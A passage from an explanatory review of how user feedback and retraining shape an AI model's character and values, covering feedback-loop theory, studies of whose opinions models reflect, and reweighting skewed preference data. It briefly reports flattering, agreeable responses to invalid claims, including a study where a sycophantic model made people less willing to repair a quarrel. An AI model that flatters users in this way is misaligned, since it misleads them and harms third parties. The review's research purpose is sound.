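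Hardt treats real text as one example of a "stable signal", a part of the data that doesn't depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction guarantees that retraining will settle, but only when the model has a weak influence on its data. Hardt's result also covers strong influence. For example, if a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated training eventually ranks items by quality. The result assumes that the model's influence on people's responses is linear. When that influence is very strong, the developer must also keep the predictions from growing without limit.

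For an assistant's character, the stable signal would be the part of people's taste that doesn't change when they use the assistant. It would also include any skew in who supplied the data.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) tested loops without user selection on several kinds of model. In their example, a dataset contains photographs of women who could equally well be doctors or nurses, and two thirds are labelled "nurse". A program that always gives the more likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If adding these photographs doubles the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A program that randomly labels two thirds of the new photographs "nurse" is less accurate but keeps the share at 67%.

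Their theorem depends on how closely a model's outputs reproduce the bias in its training data. Let δ be the largest difference between the two. If each round adds *m* items labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, the model's bias never differs from the original human bias by more than

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

If people label half of the new items, the limit is 2δ. If they label a fifth, it is 5δ.

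The experiments ranged from stable to badly unstable. An image classifier trained on data that was half dogs predicted dogs only 0.8 percentage points more often after 90 rounds, even though the model supplied four fifths of the new labels. A program that labelled people in photographs was much less stable. For activities in which 70% of the people were women, the first version answered "female" 90% of the time, rising to 97% after sixteen more rounds. For activities with mostly men, its answers shifted towards "male", so it exaggerated both stereotypes. The theorem set no useful limit here, because five times the initial error of 20 points is 100 points.

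For text, the researchers had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, complete sentences and counted the quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive output. When the model chose words partly at random, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the theorem's limit, but this method doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Deliberately overfitting the model to its training data lowered the final average to 0.8, but made the text less coherent and more often copied from the training data.

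Preference training can similarly make a chat model's output diverge from its data. With β = 0.1, 60% support for warmth produces a model that is warm 98% of the time, so δ is at least 38 points. Even if people supplied half of the new data, the limit would be 76 points, which rules out almost nothing. Taori and Hashimoto also note that, unlike in their set-up, people on the real internet post the outputs they prefer, and what people write changes over time.

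### When users disagree

Users who prefer different styles might keep a model's output varied, since each style would have its supporters. Whether a theory predicts this depends on how it represents disagreement between users.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add a random personal component to each candidate's reward. An output's score is the average of exp(reward) over these components. They prove that a model trained only on chosen outputs still converges to those with the highest score. For example, suppose 60% of users give warm answers a weight of 3 and terse ones a weight of 1, and the other 40% do the opposite. The average weights are 2.2 for warm answers and 1.8 for terse ones. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a warm answer by about 1.2, and terse answers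 eventually disappear.

The proof assumes that the personal components of different candidates are independent, as if a different person had scored each one. But a real user who likes terse answers will prefer every terse candidate. When the number of candidates is limited, the proof also requires users to disagree in the same pattern about every output, so that no style is more divisive than another. That assumption fits many character traits poorly.

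Zhao and colleagues also show that without reference data, small differences in reward can decide the outcome. If warmth and terseness earn exactly equal rewards, an even mixture lasts forever. If warmth earns 0.01 more, it eventually replaces terseness, though its share would take about 460 rounds to rise from 50% to 99%. When reference data make up more than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the training data, the model converges to a single outcome, which changes only slightly if the rewards change slightly. It is not known whether the model converges with less reference data and a limited number of candidates.

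Disagreement does protect variety if each user judges all the candidates by one consistent taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, randomly apply one of two conflicting reward functions at each choice, using the first with probability *q*. With many candidates, a round multiplies the probability of an output by

*q* exp(*r*₁)/*Z*₁ + (1 − *q*) exp(*r*₂)/*Z*₂,

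where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the averages of exp(*r*₁) and exp(*r*₂) over the model's current outputs. Dividing by these averages gives rare styles a way back. Once most answers are warm, people who like warmth spread their choices over many similar answers, while people who like terseness concentrate theirs on the few terse ones.

With the same 60% and 40% of users and the same three-to-one weights, the formula settles at 70% warm and 30% terse. As each group's liking for the other's favourites falls towards zero, the warm share approaches 60%, the share of choices made by the group that prefers warm answers. Falahati and colleagues proved this convergence for favourites that don't overlap, assuming very many candidates, exact retraining, and that answers outside both groups' favourites become less common every round. Under stricter versions of these conditions, the result is a weighted Nash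 bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise. This is the mixture that maximises the product of the two groups' gains, each raised to the power of the group's share.

Terse answers are less protected when the preference for them is mild. If that preference has three times the weight of the preference for warmth, terse answers vanish once the group that likes warmth exceeds 75% of users. If it has only 1.5 times the weight, they vanish once that group exceeds 60%.

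The outcome also depends on how many answers people see. Suppose 60% of users always choose a warm answer if they can, and 40% always choose a terse one. With four candidates, the model settles at about 68% warm. With only two, terse answers disappear at the pace shown in the two-candidate column of the first table. In general, a style whose supporters always choose it when they can survives only if they make up more than 1/*K* of users, where *K* is the number of candidates. Chat developers usually ask people to compare two answers, so if they trained the next model by imitating the winners, any style with less than half of the support would disappear.

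In the experiments, the variety of the output also depended on how evenly the groups shared influence. In the image experiment, Falahati and colleagues gave each of two simulated groups a favourite class. When the groups had equal influence, the output was about as varied as if it contained three equally common classes. When one group made 70% of the choices, the generator produced practically a single class. The theory predicts a better outcome than this for the smaller group when tastes are strongly opposed and there are many candidates. With five equally influential groups, the images were more varied and more realistic than with two.

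In another test, the researchers repeatedly retrained GPT-2 for two groups that wanted texts of different lengths. The model kept more variety in length when the two target lengths were further apart. In a simple simulation with points on a plane, two groups whose favourite points were close together ended up with a single compromise between them. A chat model might similarly merge chatty and cordial styles into one but keep chatty and clipped styles separate.

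Keeping both styles doesn't correct a skewed user base, because *q* is a group's share of the choices, not its share of the population. Falahati and colleagues note that *q* can instead be a policy decision, but the developer would then have to know which group made each choice.

### When the model changes its users

All these results assume that people's tastes stay fixed. If using a model changes what people want, a developer may mistake the model's influence for new evidence of public taste. Qiu, He and colleagues studied this preference shift in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), using a proof, a simulation and records of real conversations. These three kinds of evidence differ greatly in how much they can show.

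The proof concerns beliefs about a fact. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of some unknown quantity and also consults a language model, which forms its own estimate from everyone's current beliefs. People treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own opinions twice, the model learns the resulting overconfidence, and the cycle continues. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the model's trust in each of them and λ₂ each person's trust in the model. If

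(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to settle on a false answer, however many measurements its members take. At or below 1, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Large user bases don't automatically cross the threshold, because the model may give each person's opinion less weight as their number grows.

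The theorem doesn't apply directly to character, because there is no true answer to how chatty an assistant should be. But the same double counting occurs if a developer treats approval from people who have got used to a chatty assistant as independent support for making it chattier.

The simulation used 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether a shrinking population would benefit young people. Another copy played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the others then revised their views. On all four topics, opinions that had varied widely converged near one end of the scale. But the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, and all of them ran on the same model. Some of the convergence may reflect that model's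 own leanings or tendency to agree.

For the observational test, Qiu and colleagues had a language model extract over five million concepts from the WildChat conversations. They arranged the concepts in a tree, from general to specific, and counted messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random usually belonged to distant branches. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

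Over the year of data, this diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also looked at the three dates on which WildChat switched to a new version of either model. If the new versions had learned from more recent users and passed their ideas on to others, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at each switch. On the main measure, it did all three times. Other measures mostly agreed for two of the dates but were mixed for the third, with one showing an upward bend.

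A changing mix of users could produce the same pattern, for instance if a new version drove away people with unusual concerns or attracted many with similar ones. The researchers therefore compared the most active 1% of users with themselves before and after each switch, while controlling for language, the passage of time and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). The comparison includes only heavy users who stayed, and they may differ from other users.

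Other explanations are harder to exclude. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, and WildChat has no GPT-4 data for four months. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides the age of its training data, so even if the switch had a real effect, that wouldn't show that a feedback loop caused it. And a person who raises fewer topics with a chatbot may still want the same things from it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. Outside researchers could run one with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some people.

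### Tastes that follow the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds changing tastes to Ferbach and colleagues' theory. After each round, users' shared preference moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average of what the model now produces. With no reference data, the system has many possible end states. Any output that starts out common enough in the model and popular enough with users takes over completely. Users then prefer what the model produces, so they would rate it highly. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point.

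The amount of real data the proof requires depends on how sharply users distinguish between outputs. At the sharpness the researchers used in their experiments, chosen outputs could make up only about one part in ten billion of the training data. Yet in those experiments, an image generator trained on 10% chosen images and 90% real photographs kept its ten classes nearly equal for 20 rounds, whichever class users had preferred at the start. The proof is therefore little help in deciding how much real data a developer needs.

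The experiments without real data are weaker evidence about preference shift than the title suggests. The simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. But the users' taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, and Ferbach and colleagues had seen the same collapse with a taste that never changed, so selection alone was enough to produce it. Varying how quickly tastes adapted mainly changed how fast they moved, not whether one class came to dominate.

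Wei and colleagues also showed that the choice of real data matters, not just the amount. They wanted each of four expensive classes to keep at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when real photographs spread evenly across the classes made up half of the training data, but a third was enough when the photographs were weighted towards those four. The theory uses one average taste for all users, so it can't represent two groups whose tastes move in different directions, or a group that stops using the model.

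A model can also make its users sound more alike, which is narrowing on the human side. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe people who write with an assistant's help. Each person's style settles at

(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style,

where λ measures how far the person conforms. Suppose Ann likes to use 10 semicolons per thousand words and Bill likes to use 30, and both have a λ of 0.6. The results depend on the assistant as follows:

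| Assistant | Its semicolons | Ann's | Bill's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Never retrained | 5 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| Retrained equally on both | 20 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| Retrained mostly (90%) on Bill | 28 | 20.8 | 28.8 | 8 |

In this theory, sharing an assistant narrows the gap between Ann and Bill from 20 to 8, and retraining it on their writing doesn't change the gap further. Thejaswi and colleagues proved this for any number of people who all conform equally. Retraining does change the style that everyone moves towards. When Bill supplies most of the text, this skew misrepresents Ann, who ends up using twice as many semicolons as she would like.

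People who conform less also have more influence on a retrained assistant, because their writing continues to reflect their own preferences. If Ann's λ were 0.8 and Bill's 0.2, and both supplied equal amounts of text, Bill's taste would count four times as much as Ann's in the assistant's final style. In simulations with 100 writers who conformed to different degrees, retraining left less variety than a fixed assistant did. Personal assistants that learned mainly from their own user preserved more variety. The final diversity score was 0.171 when each assistant learned only from its own user, compared with 0.057 when every assistant learned only from the whole group.

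Losing some variety may be worthwhile, since shared conventions make writing easier to read. The researchers also analysed writers who choose how far to conform, and found that those who conform at all go further than is best for the group if others value distinctive writing, because each writer ignores the loss to those others. If nobody values distinctiveness, the convergence does no harm.

These equations are not backed by data from real writers, and they leave out all other influences on style, such as colleagues, editors and books. They also keep each person's preferred style fixed. Ann writes more like the assistant but would still rather use 10 semicolons, so a developer who inferred her preference from her text would wrongly conclude that it had changed. Asking her to choose between two finished passages, without the assistant's help, would be a better test of her preference.

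## How far a model's character departs from wider human preferences

Before measuring how far a model misrepresents people's preferences, researchers have to choose a target population, such as the model's current users, everyone its answers affect, the citizens of one country or all of humanity. The same model can represent one of these populations well and another poorly.

### Choosing whom to measure against

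In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In surveys, 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy. If everyone else chose democracy, the model agreed with 59% of Americans but only 17% of Russians. In a population split equally between the two countries, 62% would choose the economy. A developer who compared the model only with Americans would find that it agreed with the majority, even though it disagreed with most of the combined population.

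Current users are the easiest population to sample, but they can differ from their country's citizens as a whole. About half of American citizens, for example, never use a chatbot. The people a model affects are much harder to identify. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who uses a language model to write clinical notes. The patient never sees the model but depends on the notes, and so may relatives, insurers and hospital managers. Ziems and colleagues know of no formula for deciding which of these people to put first, but they suggest asking who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed. Researchers can't draw a random sample from a population with no clear boundary, so they have mostly compared models with the citizens of particular countries.

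### A score for opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, devised a score that researchers still use. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, and compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who had picked it. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where moving everybody by one option costs 1. This takes account of the order of the options. If the whole public answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". For a question with *N* options, the score is

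1 − distance/(*N* − 1),

and the researchers averaged it over all the questions. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose a question has four options, the public is spread evenly across them, and the model always picks the last one. Turning the public's answers into the model's takes these moves:

| Public's answer | Share | Steps to the last option | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
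| Second | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Third | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 25% | 0 | 0 |

The distance is 1.5 and the largest possible distance is 3, so the model scores 0.5. A model that always picked the third option would score 0.67, even though it also expresses only one of four equally common views. If half the public picked the first option and half the last, any single answer would score 0.5, even one in the middle. A low score can therefore mean either that a model leans one way or just that it gives one answer where people give several.

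Both problems showed up in the results. None of the nine models matched the American public as well as even the least typical of 60 demographic groups did. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The OpenAI models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. But two of OpenAI's models, davinci, which had only the first stage of training, and the later text-davinci-003, which had learned from human feedback, compare like this:

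| Score for | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The newer model resembled liberals less than the older one did. It usually put over 99% of its probability on a single option, and liberals don't agree with one another that much. The score fell by 0.053 for liberals and by 0.111 for very conservative people, so perhaps half of the drop for very conservative people came from the model's certainty and the rest from its political lean. This split is rough because the models also differed in other ways.

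### More recent models

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, still had the lean. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated the test on nearly the same questions and reported scores of 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. The gap of 0.047 is close to the gap of 0.038 between text-davinci-003's scores for liberals and conservatives, though party and ideology divide people differently.

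Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work. When no country was mentioned, the models' answers differed from people's by an average of 0.31 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. These figures overstate the mismatch because the study compared one answer from a model with the answers of a whole population. If people are spread evenly over four options, even the best single answer is 0.33 away.

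GPT-5.4's gap shrank by only 0.007 when the prompt mentioned that the user came from a certain country, but by 0.073 when the prompt asked how a person from that country would answer. GPT-5.4 can evidently predict other people's values better than its default answers reflect them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap shrank by nearly the same amount with both prompts, 0.018 and 0.019 respectively.

Newer models can also estimate national values fairly well. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten of the survey's questions. The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed positions, but their estimates lagged several years behind and rarely reproduced a reversal in a country's values. The study tested knowledge rather than character, since a model can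 describe a country's values accurately without showing them in its own behavior. But a developer who used a model's estimates in place of a survey would be aiming at the values the public held some years ago.

For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, framed for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. It was −0.43 for Japan, meaning the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models relied on an old stereotype of a group-minded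 country. The models were far more individualist than the surveys on women's careers after marriage, but slightly more deferential on challenging a manager.

The average of 0.76 depends on the doubtful assumption that a 3 for a piece of advice means the same as a 3 on a rescaled survey question about a topic such as divorce. If the two scales don't match, the average could be much larger or smaller. The contrast between countries is more reliable, but part of it would appear even if the model gave everyone identical advice, because the gap would be largest wherever local values were furthest from that advice.

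### People vary more than models do

Two large projects asked people to judge chatbots' answers, because surveys about politics and religion weren't designed for chatbots. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, including groups matched to the British and American censuses. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, about two thirds of them on the participants' values or on controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

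The rankings depended on who was rating. Meta's small Llama model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model climbed seven in Africa. Chance also affected the rankings, since different samples of 100 people produced quite different winners. When shown with three random rivals, the most popular model among Americans would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a model of average appeal. Some of the remaining 55% is noise rather than a settled preference for another model, because people choose inconsistently between answers they like about equally.

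Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting small panels choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the American sample less well than representative panels' choices did. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole but left non-white people worse off, so a developer who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels.

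In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) directly compared the variety among people with the variety among models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers. The researchers had prepared three answers, two with opposing values and one balanced between them. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

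Most of the requests tested two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. In all five countries people clustered around the balanced answers, but each of the four combinations of values had many supporters. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words, and GPT-4o classified the values in their answers. In English, all 21 models gave almost entirely secular, self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

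The study probably overstates how much more people vary than models do. If the requests were divided evenly, each person's position on a dimension came from about seven choices, and each model's from about three times as many requests. A few arbitrary choices could make two people with the same taste look different. But random choices can't explain why the people centred on the middle and every model leaned the same way.

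When the researchers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values in a single prompt, at least one answer was traditional 60% of the time on average, compared with 15% for four independent answers. So the difference also isn't due to a lack of knowledge. The researchers used the single-prompt method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, compared with 27,172 in PRISM. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can separate disagreement between people from differences between requests.

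### Opinions are only part of character

A model could match the public's views on gun control perfectly and still strike most people as cold. Much less is known about people's preferences for warmth, bluntness or deference than about their opinions, because national surveys don't cover them. Community Alignment comes closer to measuring them, since a reply to someone who is grieving can draw on faith or avoid it, and that choice affects the tone as well as the values.

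Before they chatted, PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities in a model. They largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. In the conversations, they gave lower ratings to refusals and to remarks such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and higher ratings to answers that ended with a question. But the features of this kind that Kirk and colleagues tested explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. The qualities participants had rated as important were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. A poll about how an ideal assistant should behave may therefore be a poor way to predict which assistant people enjoy.

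Petrova and colleagues asked British and American participants to judge a model's communication style, including tone and personality, separately from how well it did the task. xAI's Grok 3 came second for the task and eighth for style, so people can tell the two apart. But the style question also covered wording and the amount of detail, so a terse expert and a chatty one could get the same mark for opposite reasons. To find out how many people want a blunter assistant, researchers would have to show a national sample the same advice written bluntly and gently. No one seems to have published such a result.

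### How much of the gap comes from users

Much of the gap between a model's preferences and the public's may exist before anyone gives feedback, so the gap alone isn't evidence that users caused it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the one built on Google's Gemma rated versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama rated versions of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models after their first stage of training on general text, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. Two companies with the same users could therefore end up with models that have different characters.

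The example answers used in training also shape a model's stances. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how small Llama and Qwen models answered questions on subjects such as immigration during training. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration. Users wrote WildChat's questions, but the model learned its neutral stance by imitating the replies, which came from ChatGPT, an older model that tended to avoid taking sides.

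Later training on preference data usually changed the models' values less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the chosen and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. When they built pairs with opposing values, preference training could change a model's values considerably. The Community Alignment researchers found the same limit. They had a judge model always pick the more traditional of PRISM's original answers, but a model trained on those choices was hardly more traditional than before, and the results were similar for the other values they tried. With deliberately varied answers, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Even if many users hold a value, their choices can't move a model towards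 it when none of the answers express it.

When training data do contain opposing views, the balance between them strongly affects the model's answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on survey answers that matched the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied each group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. Under all five training sequences they tried, the models exaggerated the imbalance when they answered directly. When the models reasoned first, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data, so models that reason before replying may exaggerate less.

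Removing a lean was harder than creating one. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed it, but direct preference optimisation left most of it in place unless the new data clearly favoured the other side. A lean that came from a product's early users could therefore remain after those users have left. When Liu and colleagues trained new models to imitate a biased model's answers, the new models picked up its lean even though none of the examples asked for an opinion. A developer that trains a model on a rival's outputs may therefore also pick up the preferences of the rival's users.

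Paid annotators may be another cause. The OpenAI models that leaned towards educated liberals resembled the annotators OpenAI had described in a paper, almost none of whom were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated answers for its commercial models. The Anthropic model is a counterexample, because the people who supplied its human feedback roughly matched the US census. A representative pool doesn't guarantee a representative model, since training can exaggerate a majority. For example, raising the American odds on the economy question (41.2 to 58.8) to about the twelfth power gives the model's 1.35%. A weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, with β at about 0.08, could have that effect. The calculation is only an illustration, since the raters were comparing chat answers, not voting on the economy. Durmus and colleagues also varied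 the amount of training on human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, which suggests that the earlier stages of training matter more.

Developers' written rules also contribute, but researchers have barely measured how much. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's individualist advice is consistent with a constitution that values personal autonomy. Claude's constitution can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 had a slightly larger gap than Claude (0.92 against 0.89) under another company's rules.

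Ordinary skew in a user base is too small to explain the largest gaps by itself. If a group is over-represented by 20 points and its approval of some trait is 30 points above everyone else's, the signals from users overstate approval by only 6 points, whereas the Anthropic model was 40 points away from Americans on the economy question. Either training amplifies the error heavily or most of the gap has another cause. For opinions, the second explanation fits better, because users seldom get to choose between answers with different values. Users probably have the most influence on tone, which these studies measured least, since a small weight on heart reactions made Meta's assistant more cheerful for everyone.

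### Whom a character should represent

None of this settles whose preferences a model ought to reflect. Many developers would say that a product should suit its users, because they put up with its manner every day, many of them pay for it, and anyone with other tastes can choose a rival. An assistant for accountants, for example, doesn't need to please teenagers. But a model's character affects who uses it, so by this standard, driving away the people it suits badly would count as progress. A defender could reply that the right population is everyone who would use the assistant if it suited them. But that population includes people who don't use it now, and the developer can't learn their preferences from clicks.

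People who will never want a widely used model may also have a claim on how it behaves. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to repair a quarrel. The other person in the quarrel was also harmed but had no way to rate the model's response. The patient in the clinical example is in the same position. These people have a stake in how the model treats them, but they may not care whether it is chatty. Giving them an equal vote on its tone could make the assistant worse for its users without helping anybody. Their interests are a better reason to set firm limits on what a model may do to others than to poll more people about its manner.

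Others think a model's character should follow good reasons, whatever a poll finds. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model that matches a group's opinions might also match its racism, and they warn developers against treating their score as a target. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, as when someone wants a humanlike companion despite evidence of harm. The average Indian survey answer on gender roles is likewise a poor reason to tell a particular Indian woman to give up her career, because she asked about her own life and may have asked a machine because she disagrees with her neighbours.

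But somebody has to decide which reasons are good, and a developer's staff are a smaller and less typical group than almost any user base. The people who write a model's rules may consider personal autonomy a neutral value, while a family in Lagos may see it as one side of an argument. Publishing the rules lets outsiders object, and public-input exercises can involve more people in writing them, but neither resolves the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues recommend that developers at least disclose how people disagreed before combining their preferences into one result.

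These positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different traits. Users have the best claim to decide how long or how warm an answer should be. People outside the conversation have a claim to protection from its effects. Honesty shouldn't depend on a vote, because people would often vote for flattery. Traits that fall into more than one of these categories are harder to settle. For example, a religious user struggling with a loss may find a secular reply hollow, while a secular user may find talk of faith intrusive. Both are right about what would comfort them, so an assistant they both use has to pick a default or ask.

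## Correcting for a skewed user base

A developer that has chosen a target population can try to correct for groups that are under-represented among its users. It can give some signals more weight than others, train in a way that protects small groups, or let the assistant adapt to each user. It can also use written rules, which the public may help write, to set some traits regardless of what users click.

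### Weighting the signals

If a poll reaches too few older people, pollsters give more weight to the ones it did reach. A developer can do the same with preference data by weighting each signal by its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the signals. Suppose people over 65 make up 25% of the target population but send 10% of the signals. Each of their signals then counts as 2.5, and everyone else's as about 0.83. In the earlier example, where students left 68% of the ratings, weighting each group by its share of the users lowers apparent approval of a casual tone from about 60% to the true figure of 49%.

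Weighted data are noisier, because a few people's choices count for a lot. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and *q* of the signals, the weighted data are roughly as informative as an unweighted sample with this fraction of the signals:

1 / [*p*²/*q* + (1 − *p*)²/(1 − *q*)].

If older people are 25% of the population but send 10% of the signals, weighting the signals to match the population reduces the effective sample size to 80%, so 10,000 signals are about as informative as 8,000 from a representative sample. If older people send only 1% of the signals, the effective sample size falls to about 15%. Each of their 100 signals then counts 33 times as much as anyone else's, and a few eccentric raters could change the result.

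A product with hundreds of millions of users can lose most of its sample this way and still have enough data. But weights only multiply signals that exist, so they can't recover the preferences of people who never use the product. Weighting also works only if the people in a group who respond are like those who don't. Suppose older people are a quarter of the population, and 40% of them like chatty answers, compared with 50% of everyone else. Overall, 47.5% of the population likes them. But older people are only a tenth of those who rate answers, and 80% of these older raters like chatty answers, because most of those who don't have stopped using the assistant. Approval is 53% in the raw signals and 57.5% after weighting. The correction nearly doubles the error because it gives more weight to older people whose preferences are unusual for their group.

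*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) sampled AI users, so it weighted the sample to match the estimated population of AI users. Weighting it to match all adults would have been a mistake, because the sample would have resembled non-users in age and education even though everyone in it had chosen to use AI.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested weighting on small Llama models. They used the PRISM ratings and borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, which pick members by lottery within demographic quotas. Their lottery covered seven characteristics, including age, religion and education, and maximized the chance of selection for the person least likely to be picked. One model trained only on the choices of a single panel of 145 people. Another trained on everyone's choices, weighted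 by each person's chance of selection. In both cases, a person's total weight didn't depend on how many answers they had rated.

The researchers judged the models by a list of principles that a representative American panel had helped to write. The model trained on the panel came first, and the weighted model beat the unweighted one. It is odd that the panel beat weighting, because weighting uses much more data and the researchers proved that it has the same goal as training on an average panel. This particular panel may have done well by chance, but training on PRISM's own representative American sample also beat weighting, which suggests that recruiting the right people works better than correcting for their absence.

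A panel that meets demographic quotas can still differ from the population it is meant to represent. PRISM had 1,500 participants, but the largest panel that could meet all the quotas had only 145. The quotas also treated each characteristic separately, so a panel could have enough women and enough older people but too few older women. Although the target was American adults, the panel included people in other countries.

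Developers also need to know which group each user belongs to, but public preference datasets rarely record this. Meta's chat team instead balanced its data by things it could observe, such as language and the purpose of a conversation. Such balancing could also help with flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three preference datasets and found that people generally had only a weak preference for more agreeable answers, often where agreement was justified. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, however, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, raters chose it 2.3 points less often. The paper suggests recruiting representative raters and balancing the data by whether users' claims are valid. The two datasets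 also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the contrast may not come from who the raters were.

### A separate reward model for each group

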